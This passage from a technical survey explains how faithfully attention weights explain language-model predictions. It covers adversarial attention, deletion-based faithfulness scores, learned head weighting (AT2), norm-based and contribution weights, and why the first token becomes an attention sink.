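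Next they trained a rival model, which they called an adversary. Its training rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions $\hat{y}$ while moving its attention weights $\alpha$ as far away as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ is the original model. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the KL term counts. Unlike the earlier search, this method produces one set of parameters that has to work for every text.

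Such adversaries did exist, though they were less extreme than the hand-made weights. On film reviews with $\lambda$ at 0.001, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's 0.902. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, while its weights differed by 0.615, where the maximum is 0.69. This answers, in Jain and Wallace's favour, the objection that the alternatives were artificial. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied a good deal for texts without signs of diabetes, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

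The last test gave the weights to a simpler model, which scores each word without seeing its neighbours and then combines the scores using whatever weights it is given. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the simpler model. The table gives F1 scores for the recurrent network and the simpler model.

| Task | Network, own weights | Network, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, network's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
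| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The weights of an ordinary network improve the simple model on every task, while the adversary's weights do worse than uniform weights on both film review tasks. This is good evidence that ordinary training leads a network to attend to informative words, but much weaker evidence that the network relied on those words for a particular prediction, because any good list of sentiment words would pass the same test.

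### What the two sides came to agree on

Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe later gave a joint talk about their dispute. Their slides, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), summarise how Jain and Wallace had answered the criticism. Jain and Wallace agreed that one should judge the whole attention model, not one set of weights, but asked why papers then present heatmaps for a handful of examples. They also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. The trained adversary makes this question hard to avoid, because two models made nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights.

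They partly conceded the point about the correlations. Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words equally, so in a long text the many words with tiny weights can lower it even if both measures agree on the few top-ranked words. It is also unclear which measure attention should agree with. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed well with each other in these experiments, which makes attention the exception. But *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods tend to disagree with each other, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show which of two methods is wrong.

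By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation, depending on the model and the data. They also agreed that researchers have to evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately.

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had skipped a more basic question, which was why anyone should use attention for this purpose at all. Both sides wanted to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and *input-attribution methods*, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency methods, are designed to measure that. One of these methods multiplies the gradient for each word by the word's input vector, which gives a number that can be negative. Integrated gradients is similar, but averages the gradient over steps from a blank input to the real one. Occlusion blanks out each word in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. All of these methods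 cover the whole computation from the input words to the prediction, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle.

Bastings and Filippova point out that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, in reply to the usual defence that attention requires no extra computation. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients. They still think attention is worth studying for someone who wants to know what it does in a model. They don't claim that input attribution is always reliable, and they cite evidence that some of its methods give unintuitive results.

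### Testing an explanation by deleting words

To compare explanations, researchers need a score. The ERASER benchmark, a collection of datasets from 2020, made two of them standard. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction for text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

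where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and $f(r)$ is the probability for those words alone. *Comprehensiveness* should be high, because the prediction should suffer when the important words are gone. *Sufficiency* should be low, despite its name, because the important words should be enough to support the prediction by themselves.

The score of 1.2 for the review about the dull plot corresponds to a probability of 0.77 for "positive". In this example, we assume that deleting a word leaves the vectors and relative weights of the others unchanged.

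| Explanation | Probability without the word | Probability with the word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "superb" | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.21 |
| "dull" | 0.97 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.65 |

These scores clearly distinguish the two words, even though their attention weights are close. The negative comprehensiveness of "dull" shows that the word counted against the prediction, so deletion can show the sign of a word's effect, which a heatmap does not.

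The scores can also miss words that matter. If a review calls a film "superb and moving", deleting "superb" may barely change the prediction because "moving" is enough to support it. Comprehensiveness for "superb" is then close to zero, even though the model used the word. Deleting both words would reveal the effect, but the number of combinations grows too fast to try them all.

A more serious objection is that deletion produces texts unlike anything the model saw in training. Bastings and Filippova point out that the probability may drop because the text has become strange rather than because an important word is missing. This especially affects sufficiency, since the model may have to make a prediction from a single word or a few disconnected ones. Deleting the same number of random words gives a baseline for the damage from deletion in general, but it doesn't fully solve the problem,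 because losing a verb can make a sentence stranger than losing an adjective. Serrano and Smith had a related concern, and rescaled the remaining attention weights to avoid giving the classifier smaller vectors than any in its training.

### Which arguments apply to transformers

The finding about encoders applies more strongly to transformers. A recurrent network mixes words once before its attention layer, but by the last layer of Qwen3-8B, 35 layers have already mixed information between positions. A high weight on the position of "cup" in the last layer is therefore a weight on information from several positions, not on the word "cup" alone. A common shortcut for BERT was to average the last layer's attention from the classification token over heads, which ignores all the earlier mixing.

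The simple formula for removing a word doesn't apply to a transformer layer, because the layer has many heads, a residual connection and a feed-forward network. But an attention weight still doesn't account for the vector it multiplies, which value-aware measures try to correct, and the sign problem also remains.

Alternative attention weights also exist for transformers. Bastings and Filippova describe a training method that lowers the weights on chosen words while the model demonstrably still uses them, and Jain and Wiegreffe report that it works on BERT. A model can therefore be trained to rely on a word such as "she" without its attention map showing it. This doesn't show that the same happens in ordinarily trained models.

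Some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers did almost as well with uniform attention weights, but Bastings and Filippova cite work in which uniform weights made translation models much worse. A language model that can't choose where to attend can't do much with context, so it clearly needs attention as a whole.

Averaged attention weights may explain little of a model's behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models that are told not to use a certain word but sometimes use it anyway. Where the pull towards the word was strong, the forbidden word in the instruction got an average weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The words "Do not" got 0.006 in both cases. These weights are averages over heads, so a few heads could still behave differently in failures.

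### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging treats every head as equally informative, and nothing requires this. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned how much each head's weights reveal about the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2, gives every source $s_i$ (a token or a sentence in the prompt) the score

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

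where $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer. Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, which stays the same for every prompt.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed a random half of the sources 32 times for each, by blocking attention to the removed tokens in all layers. Each time, they recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked these changes as closely as possible. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer afterward needs only its attention weights.

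The heads differ a great deal. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to find a player's shortest field goal in a match report, head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the text (27, 21 and 25 yards). Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads, as the usual method does, gave the highest score to a token with no obvious connection to the answer.

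Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with summaries and questions about texts. They also used it to trace a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's final answers back to its written reasoning. They measured how far the probability of the answer fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing sources at random. AT2 beat average attention and a gradient method on both measures. It did about as well as a method that fits new scores to each answer and needs at least 32 extra runs each time. Average attention did particularly poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients from a general dataset worked nearly as well as those from the task itself, so they seem to capture something stable about the heads.

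AT2 took less than half the time of a single run of the model, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. In a question-answering test with many irrelevant passages, the models gave better answers after AT2 removed the passages with low scores.

These results partly support both sides. Attention weights contain enough information to predict what happens when text is removed, which would be impossible if they were arbitrary. But fitting AT2 took thousands of removals to determine which heads to rely on, and nobody could have determined this from the maps alone. The coefficients also only partly solve the sign problem. A negative coefficient makes a whole head count against an answer, but it can't give opposite signs to "superb" and "dull" if the same head attends to both.

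The comparison with gradients doesn't settle Bastings and Filippova's question. The gradient method in these tests added up the sizes of the gradients, ignoring their signs. Bastings and Filippova would call this a measure of sensitivity, which they distinguish from methods such as integrated gradients that estimate how much a word adds to the prediction. AT2 also has an advantage because it is trained and scored on the same kind of removal. If blocking half of a text changes a model's output for reasons unrelated to the missing content, AT2 can learn to predict those changes and score well for it.

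### What each side has established

A high attention weight is not enough evidence that a token mattered. Critics have shown that models can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, and that removing the item with the highest weight often doesn't change the prediction. But their results also show that the weights carry some information, since they identify important items better than random choice does.

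The defenders have shown that ordinary training produces weights that carry information about which words are useful, and that the value of this information varies with the task and the model. They have also shown that alternative weights need a baseline, because retraining alone can change the weights. They have not shown how to look at one heatmap and tell whether it is faithful.

Bastings and Filippova's argument holds for anyone who wants to know which words influenced one prediction and can run a backward pass or delete words. AT2 makes attention a reasonable choice when there are many answers to check and speed matters, if someone has first calibrated that model's attention heads against the effects of removing text.

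## Weighing each token by the vector it sends

The token with the highest attention weight can contribute the least to a head's output. Suppose a head updates a position using three tokens, A, B and C, in a model whose vectors have two coordinates.

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Weight times vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.14, 0.07) |
| B | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (0.40, 0) |
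| C | 0.1 | (1, 3.5) | (0.10, 0.35) |
| Head's output | | | (0.36, 0.42) |

A dominates the attention map, but setting its vector to zero would give an output of (0.50, 0.35), which is slightly longer than the original and points in a similar direction. Researchers have corrected for this, first by including each vector's length and later by including its direction too.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the attention weight with the length of the weighted vector:

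$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, p_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|p_j\|$$

This method is called *norm-based analysis*, because "norm" is the mathematical term for a vector's length. In the example, the lengths are 0.157 for A, 0.400 for B and 0.364 for C, so B now comes first and A last. Each length is how far the output would move if that token's vector were zero and nothing else changed.

To score a token for a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up its weighted vectors from all heads, then take the length of the sum. Summing first accounts for vectors that cancel. If two heads produce exactly opposite vectors for the token, those vectors add nothing to the layer's output, however long they are.

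The correction matters only if the vectors' lengths vary. In BERT, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean, so the correction is modest for most tokens. In the most variable head, though, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Most of this variation comes from the heads' matrices, which stretch some directions more than others. The representations that enter the heads vary less in length (12%), probably because BERT has just normalised them.

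### Separators and common words in BERT

The correction is large for the separator, which heads attend to when they have no useful information to add, as Clark and colleagues suspected. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its projected value vector was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token at the start of the text, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The separator's vector therefore tends to be shorter when its weight is higher, which keeps their product small.

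*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of language models that fill in a text over several passes, explains why this leaves the representation almost unchanged. A head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths:

$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|p_j\|$$

If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a vector of length 0.1, and no other vector is longer than 4, the head's output is at most 0.49 long. The residual connection then passes on the old representation with little added to it.

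Translation models learn to do the same. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German-English model from five random starting points. All five models had a value vector close to zero for a token at the end of the German sentence, which was the end-of-sentence token in four models and the final punctuation mark in the other. They conclude that the model attends to this token to limit how much of the German text enters the translation at a given step.

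Common words also send short vectors in BERT. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, the rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of the vector and only 0.06 with the attention weight. The gap was smaller when they excluded special tokens, commas and periods, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.28. BERT's attention maps therefore tend to overstate what words like "the" contribute.

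An independent test suggests that the lengths are a modest improvement. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) gave BERT sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Raw attention weights picked out the decisive words less well than random scores did, while the lengths did much better. The study also blanked out each word in turn and measured the drop in the right answer's probability. With the maps of all layers combined, the rank correlation with these drops was −0.10 for weights and 0.19 for lengths. After further training on the task, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.14. The study's own measure, which takes the feed-forward network into account, reached 0.26 before that training and 0.31 after it.

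*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) still uses vector lengths, scoring each head by the average length of its output over a text. To test separately whether a head matters, it sets the head's output to zero. It measures the length before the output matrix is applied, so the score doesn't reflect any stretching or shrinking by that matrix.

### Word alignment in translation

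Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the lengths on word alignment, the task of matching words in a sentence to words in its translation. Their German-English translation model produces one English word at a time, using the previous English word and attention to the German sentence to predict the next. At each step, they picked the German word with the highest weight or the longest weighted vector, and matched it either to the English word just read or to the one the model had to produce. The table shows error rates against human alignments for the best of the model's six layers, averaged over five training runs.

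| Choice of German word | Error for the word just read (%) | Error for the word to be produced (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest attention weight | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Longest weighted vector | 25.0 | 41.4 |

For comparison, two older programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

These figures depend on knowing which layer is best. For the word just read, one can find that layer without human alignments by choosing the one with the longest weighted vectors on average. But the same rule selects a layer with an error rate of 83% for the word to be produced.

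Better alignment is also weak evidence that a map explains the translation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that a match with the word just read shows how similarly the model represents the two words, but gives little information about how the German text affects the next English word. Some English words also depend mostly on the translation so far. After "ladies and", the model hardly needs the German to produce "gentlemen", so it attends to the end of the German sentence. This counts as an alignment error, even though the map correctly shows that the model is using little of the German text. In their best layer, attention to these final tokens caused about 61% of the errors for the word to be produced.

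### Adding direction

Lengths don't show whether the vectors of different tokens reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, project each weighted vector onto the head's output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij}\, p_j)}{\|o_i\|^2}$$

This *contribution weight* is the share of the output that the token supplies in the output's own direction. For C in the example, the dot product is 0.36 × 0.10 + 0.42 × 0.35 = 0.183. The squared length of the output is 0.306, so C's contribution weight is 0.60. The contribution weights for one receiving position sum to 1, because the weighted vectors add up to the output:

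$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, p_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_i}{\|o_i\|^2} = 1$$

Unlike attention weights, they can be negative or greater than 1. They can also be written as a product of the attention weight, the vector's length relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|p_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, p_j)$$

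| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution weight | Length of weighted vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | **0.7** | 0.40 | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.157 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.62 | 0.65 | 0.47 | **0.400** |
| C | 0.1 | 6.58 | 0.91 | **0.60** | 0.364 |

Each measure ranks a different token first. B's weighted vector is longer than C's, but more of it is perpendicular to the output. The perpendicular parts of all the vectors must sum to zero, since the output has no part perpendicular to itself. Here, the perpendicular parts of A and C together cancel B's. The length includes B's perpendicular part, which the contribution weight ignores. Neither ranking is wrong, since removing B would still move the output further than removing C.

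Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version for the whole layer, which projects each weighted vector onto the sum of all the heads' outputs. Its values sum to 1 over all tokens and heads, so it shows how much each head adds. In the single-head version, values can become very large when vectors nearly cancel. If two weighted vectors point in opposite directions with lengths of 1 and 0.9, the output has length 0.1 and the contribution weights are 10 and −9.

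An earlier measure, in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), also accounts for direction. It treats a smaller distance between a token's vector and the output as a larger contribution. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that distance doesn't distinguish vectors that reinforce the output from vectors that oppose it, and doesn't divide the output into shares. A vector that points the same way as the output but is twice as long is as far from it as a zero vector is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone didn't include the earlier measure in their experiments, so they haven't shown that their own works better.

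### Removing tokens in order of importance

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using maths problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. They compared four ways to score a token:

1. its attention weight
2. the weight times the length of the projected value vector
3. the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
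4. the absolute value of its contribution weight, in the version for the whole layer

For each head, they averaged a token's score over all the positions that could attend to it. In every layer, they then set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and let the changes carry through to later layers. They measured the effect on perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. As with comprehensiveness and sufficiency for deleted words, if the score is good, perplexity should rise a lot when the top tokens are zeroed and only a little when the bottom ones are.

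Contribution weights did best on both counts, followed by the third measure, the second, and the attention weight. Adding direction helped most, while dividing by the length of the layer's output made only a small difference. Ranking tokens by contribution weight also allowed more low-scoring tokens to be removed before Llama-3.1-8B fell below its normal accuracy on several question-answering and reasoning tests. The advantage was smaller and less consistent when Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer.

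This is much better evidence than comparing heatmaps, since it involves four models and measures their predictions. But the main test left out attention sinks, tokens such as the first one that draw a lot of attention whatever their meaning. Attention weights and contribution weights disagree most on these tokens. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights led to a smoother decline. They see this as a failure of attention weights, which rank sinks as if they were meaningful content. By the test's own standard, however, a sudden collapse means that the models depend on the tokens removed. The main result therefore ranks the measures only for ordinary tokens.

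Low scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures rated them as unimportant. Removing the lowest-scoring tokens without protecting the sinks made the model's predictions worse early on.

Because the experiment uses absolute values, it also doesn't test whether the sign of a contribution weight means anything for the prediction. A token with a weight of −0.3 counts as more important than one with 0.2, so the result supports only the size of the weights as a measure of importance.

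### How much each factor explains

In a separate analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone asked which factors account for the differences between contribution weights. They fitted a straight line to predict the contribution weight from either one of the three factors or the product of two. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance that the line explains, for all tokens except the first.

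| Factors | Web pages | Maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.449 | 0.455 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.021 | 0.026 |

The analysis shows what an attention map alone leaves out. Attention weights explain less than half of the variance for these tokens, and the direction of the vector each token sends adds more to the explanation than its length does.

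It doesn't independently support contribution weights, though. A contribution weight is the product of these three factors, so using all three would give an $R^2$ of 1 by definition, even if the measure had nothing to do with a token's importance. The cosine also has a built-in advantage because it is the only factor that can be negative, so a product without it can't match a negative contribution weight.

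### From the head's output to the prediction

A token can supply most of a head's output and still have little effect on the prediction. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of the example's two coordinates. B then adds 0.40, C adds 0.10 and A subtracts 0.14. C has the highest contribution weight, but B has four times C's effect. For the same reason, contribution weights don't solve the sign problem. A negative value means that a token's vector points against the output of the head or layer, and that output may itself count for or against the predicted word.

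The head's output is also only one part of the new representation. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compared how much attention brings in from other tokens with how much a position keeps of its own representation, and found that other tokens contributed well below half in models like BERT. A token with a contribution weight of 0.60 can therefore supply only a small part of what reaches the feed-forward network.

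The removal tests measure predictions, but they remove many tokens from every layer at once and average each token's score over all the positions that receive from it. A name that matters a great deal to one later word and not at all to the rest would get a low score. The tests support using contribution weights to rank tokens over a whole text, but they don't show that a single cell of the map is accurate for a single prediction. Checking that would require removing that token's vector at that position and running the model again.

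## Why the first token draws so much attention

In the attention maps of most current language models, the first column is far brighter than the rest. Many positions give much of their attention to the opening token, even if that token is "The" or a newline. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed ten sentences to Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. In the third layer, the first token received 0.89 of the attention, averaged over all heads and positions. Short texts inflate this figure because early positions can attend to only a few tokens, but this effect is too small to explain it, since heads that spread their attention evenly over a ten-token sentence would give the first token an average of 0.29.

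Some heads don't have this column. Sun and colleagues count a head as having a sink if one token in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 0.3 of its attention on average. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would get about 0.07. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model they trained, 46% of heads had a sink, and 63% did after twice as much training.

Models depend on the first-token column in their attention maps. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and one way to save space is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models do badly once the first tokens have dropped out of memory. Keeping several of the first tokens along with the recent ones kept perplexity stable. They also trained a small model with an extra token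 at the start of every training text. This model needed only that token kept along with the recent ones, and its heads consistently concentrated their attention on it.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Sinks usually occur together with *massive activations*, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' representations. Sun and colleagues traced the connection in several Llama and Qwen models:

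1. A feed-forward network in an early layer writes huge values into a few coordinates of the first token's representation.
2. The residual connection carries these values through the middle layers, which typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates.
3. Before each attention step, normalisation turns the token into nearly the same vector in every text.
4. Many heads use this vector as a fixed target for their attention.
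5. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks add values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

The table shows where the values appear and disappear. Sun and colleagues give each attention block and each feed-forward block its own number, so odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks. Block 4 of Llama 2 7B is therefore the feed-forward block of the second layer.

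| Model | Number of blocks | Values appear at | Values disappear at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The gated form of the feed-forward network makes the sudden jump possible. Swish, the function in the gate, barely changes large positive numbers, so for these a hidden unit's value is close to a plain product of two dot products with the input. The sum over all units is then a quadratic function of the normalised input $h$. In the coordinates with massive activations, a single direction $s$ accounts for nearly all of it:

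$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here $k$ is the coordinate, $s$ has length 1, and $\lambda$ is unusually large. If $\lambda$ is 40, a token with $s \cdot h = 0.5$ gets a value of 10, while a token with $s \cdot h = 8$ gets 2,560. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become extreme together and keep almost fixed ratios to each other.

The first token matches $s$ because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear function to it in every text, which moves its representation towards $s$. When Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations, depending on the model. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions, though periods and newlines sometimes do because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

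Normalisation then makes representations that share one very large coordinate almost identical. For example, (1000, 1, −2, 0.5) and (1000, −3, 1, 2) each have a root mean square of about 500, so RMSNorm without its learned factors turns them into roughly (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.001) and (2, −0.006, 0.002, 0.004). A head therefore computes almost identical keys and values from them. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens.

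When "The" is the first token, a bright cell under it in an attention map has almost nothing to do with the word itself, because once the massive activations have formed, the first token contributes nearly the same vector whatever the word is.

### Competing explanations of the origin

Two other 2026 papers describe the same sequence in different terms. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that attention averages value vectors. An average of many different vectors varies less from text to text than a single vector does. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector and stands out from those of later tokens.

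Preventing the eleventh token of a text from attending to any earlier token made it a new sink in both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Increasing the distance between the token's attention output and the average output had the same effect. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not produce a sink, so the output's length alone isn't the cause. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to variance, but a fixed start token has no variance across texts and still becomes a sink, so distance from the average vector seems the better description.

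Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located the jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. They found that the normalisation just before the feed-forward network contributes to the jump, because its learned factors enlarge the first token more than the others. This is compatible with the account of Sun and colleagues, who fold these factors into the weight matrices that follow.

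Mao and colleagues dispute how general the quadratic formula is. They are criticising the 2026 paper by Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu, not the 2024 paper by Mingjie Sun and colleagues that described massive activations. The formula assumes that Swish leaves its input almost unchanged. If the input were exactly unchanged, the vectors before and after Swish would have a cosine and a length ratio of 1. Of the six models tested, only Llama 2 7B comes close on both measures, with 0.97 and 0.81. The figures are 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B.

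This criticism limits the derivation more than the overall account. Sun and colleagues worked out the formula for Llama 2 7B and acknowledged that the details differ in other models. The criticism also doesn't affect their findings about the residual connection and normalisation.

Mao and colleagues propose that one coordinate of the feed-forward network's input triggers the massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894, and in one example its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. They also gave the network random vectors and moved the largest value to a chosen coordinate. The output had massive activations when they chose coordinate 894, but not when they chose 0 or 1742. Each model has its own coordinate, and in some models the value has to be strongly negative. The output still grows with the square of this value, as in the earlier account.

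Li and colleagues single out hidden unit 7890 in the second layer of Llama 2 7B because of its large weights. Mao and colleagues also list it as one of the two units that produce the massive activations there.

One of Mao and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the coordinate doesn't fully explain the sink. They set it to different values for the first token of Llama 3.2 1B and measured the sink in the next layer. The first token kept about 0.89 of the attention at every value down to −2.5, and its share fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Ordinary tokens have values near 0 and don't become sinks, so if this coordinate alone determined which tokens do, setting it to 0 should have removed the sink. Something else in the first token's representation must help sustain it.

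### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks and massive activations depend on each other by training versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with one design choice changed at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
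| Normalise outputs, and inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a squashing function for each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Add a gate to each head | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |

The changes to normalisation greatly reduce massive activations but leave the sinks in place, so sinks can form without massive activations. Gemma 2 normalises both inputs and outputs, so its attention maps should have bright first columns even if its activations are moderate. Models can also develop sinks without feed-forward networks. A version with only attention layers had sinks in 73.9% of its heads, although its largest activation was just 637.

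Training only on later positions had the opposite effect, with fewer sinks and much larger activations. This result is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and these models had never been trained on predictions that early in a text. The models' heads might behave differently at the positions they were trained for.

None of the versions in the table has a higher perplexity than the original. Sun and colleagues conclude that either phenomenon can be suppressed without harming the model. But they measured quality only by perplexity, so the experiments don't show whether the model would get worse at tasks such as finding a fact in a long document.

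### What sinks do

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Guo, Pai and colleagues argued in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024; discussed by Cunningham and Muça Cirone) that idle heads direct their attention to the first token, called the sink. Like the separator in BERT, this token has a short projected value vector, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the representation.

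Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations could become too similar to be useful. Attention given to the first token leaves less for blending the others.

Sun and colleagues observed that heads with a sink give most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens. They think the sink helps these heads concentrate on nearby text by letting them ignore distant tokens when those don't help with the prediction.

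These three explanations can all be true. An idle head doesn't mix tokens, and a head that ignores distant text mixes fewer of them. The last two are in some tension, since one would expect a longer context to make over-mixing worse, yet the models trained only on later positions had fewer sinks. But Sun and colleagues measured sinks in those models only on short texts, so this is weak evidence against Barbero and colleagues' explanation.

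The main disagreement is over whether the sink's own vector matters. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that it actively suppresses information from other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's projected value vector has an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the others have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Many small attention weights on ordinary tokens can therefore add up to a noticeable contribution in their shared direction, which the sink's vector partly cancels.

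To test this, they shortened the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 and measured perplexity on 128 web texts. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. If the sink were only a place to put unused attention, shortening a vector that is already short should have made little difference. The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idle-head account.

Higher perplexity without the vector doesn't prove that the vector's purpose is suppression. The later layers were trained with this nearly constant vector always present, and removing any constant they rely on could raise perplexity. The directions of the heads' outputs are more specific evidence. The weakest outputs lay outside the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens, but moved into it when the sink's vector was set to zero.

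Cunningham and Muça Cirone also point out that a head's output is shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all the attention. They approximate the length of the output as

$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\|p_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

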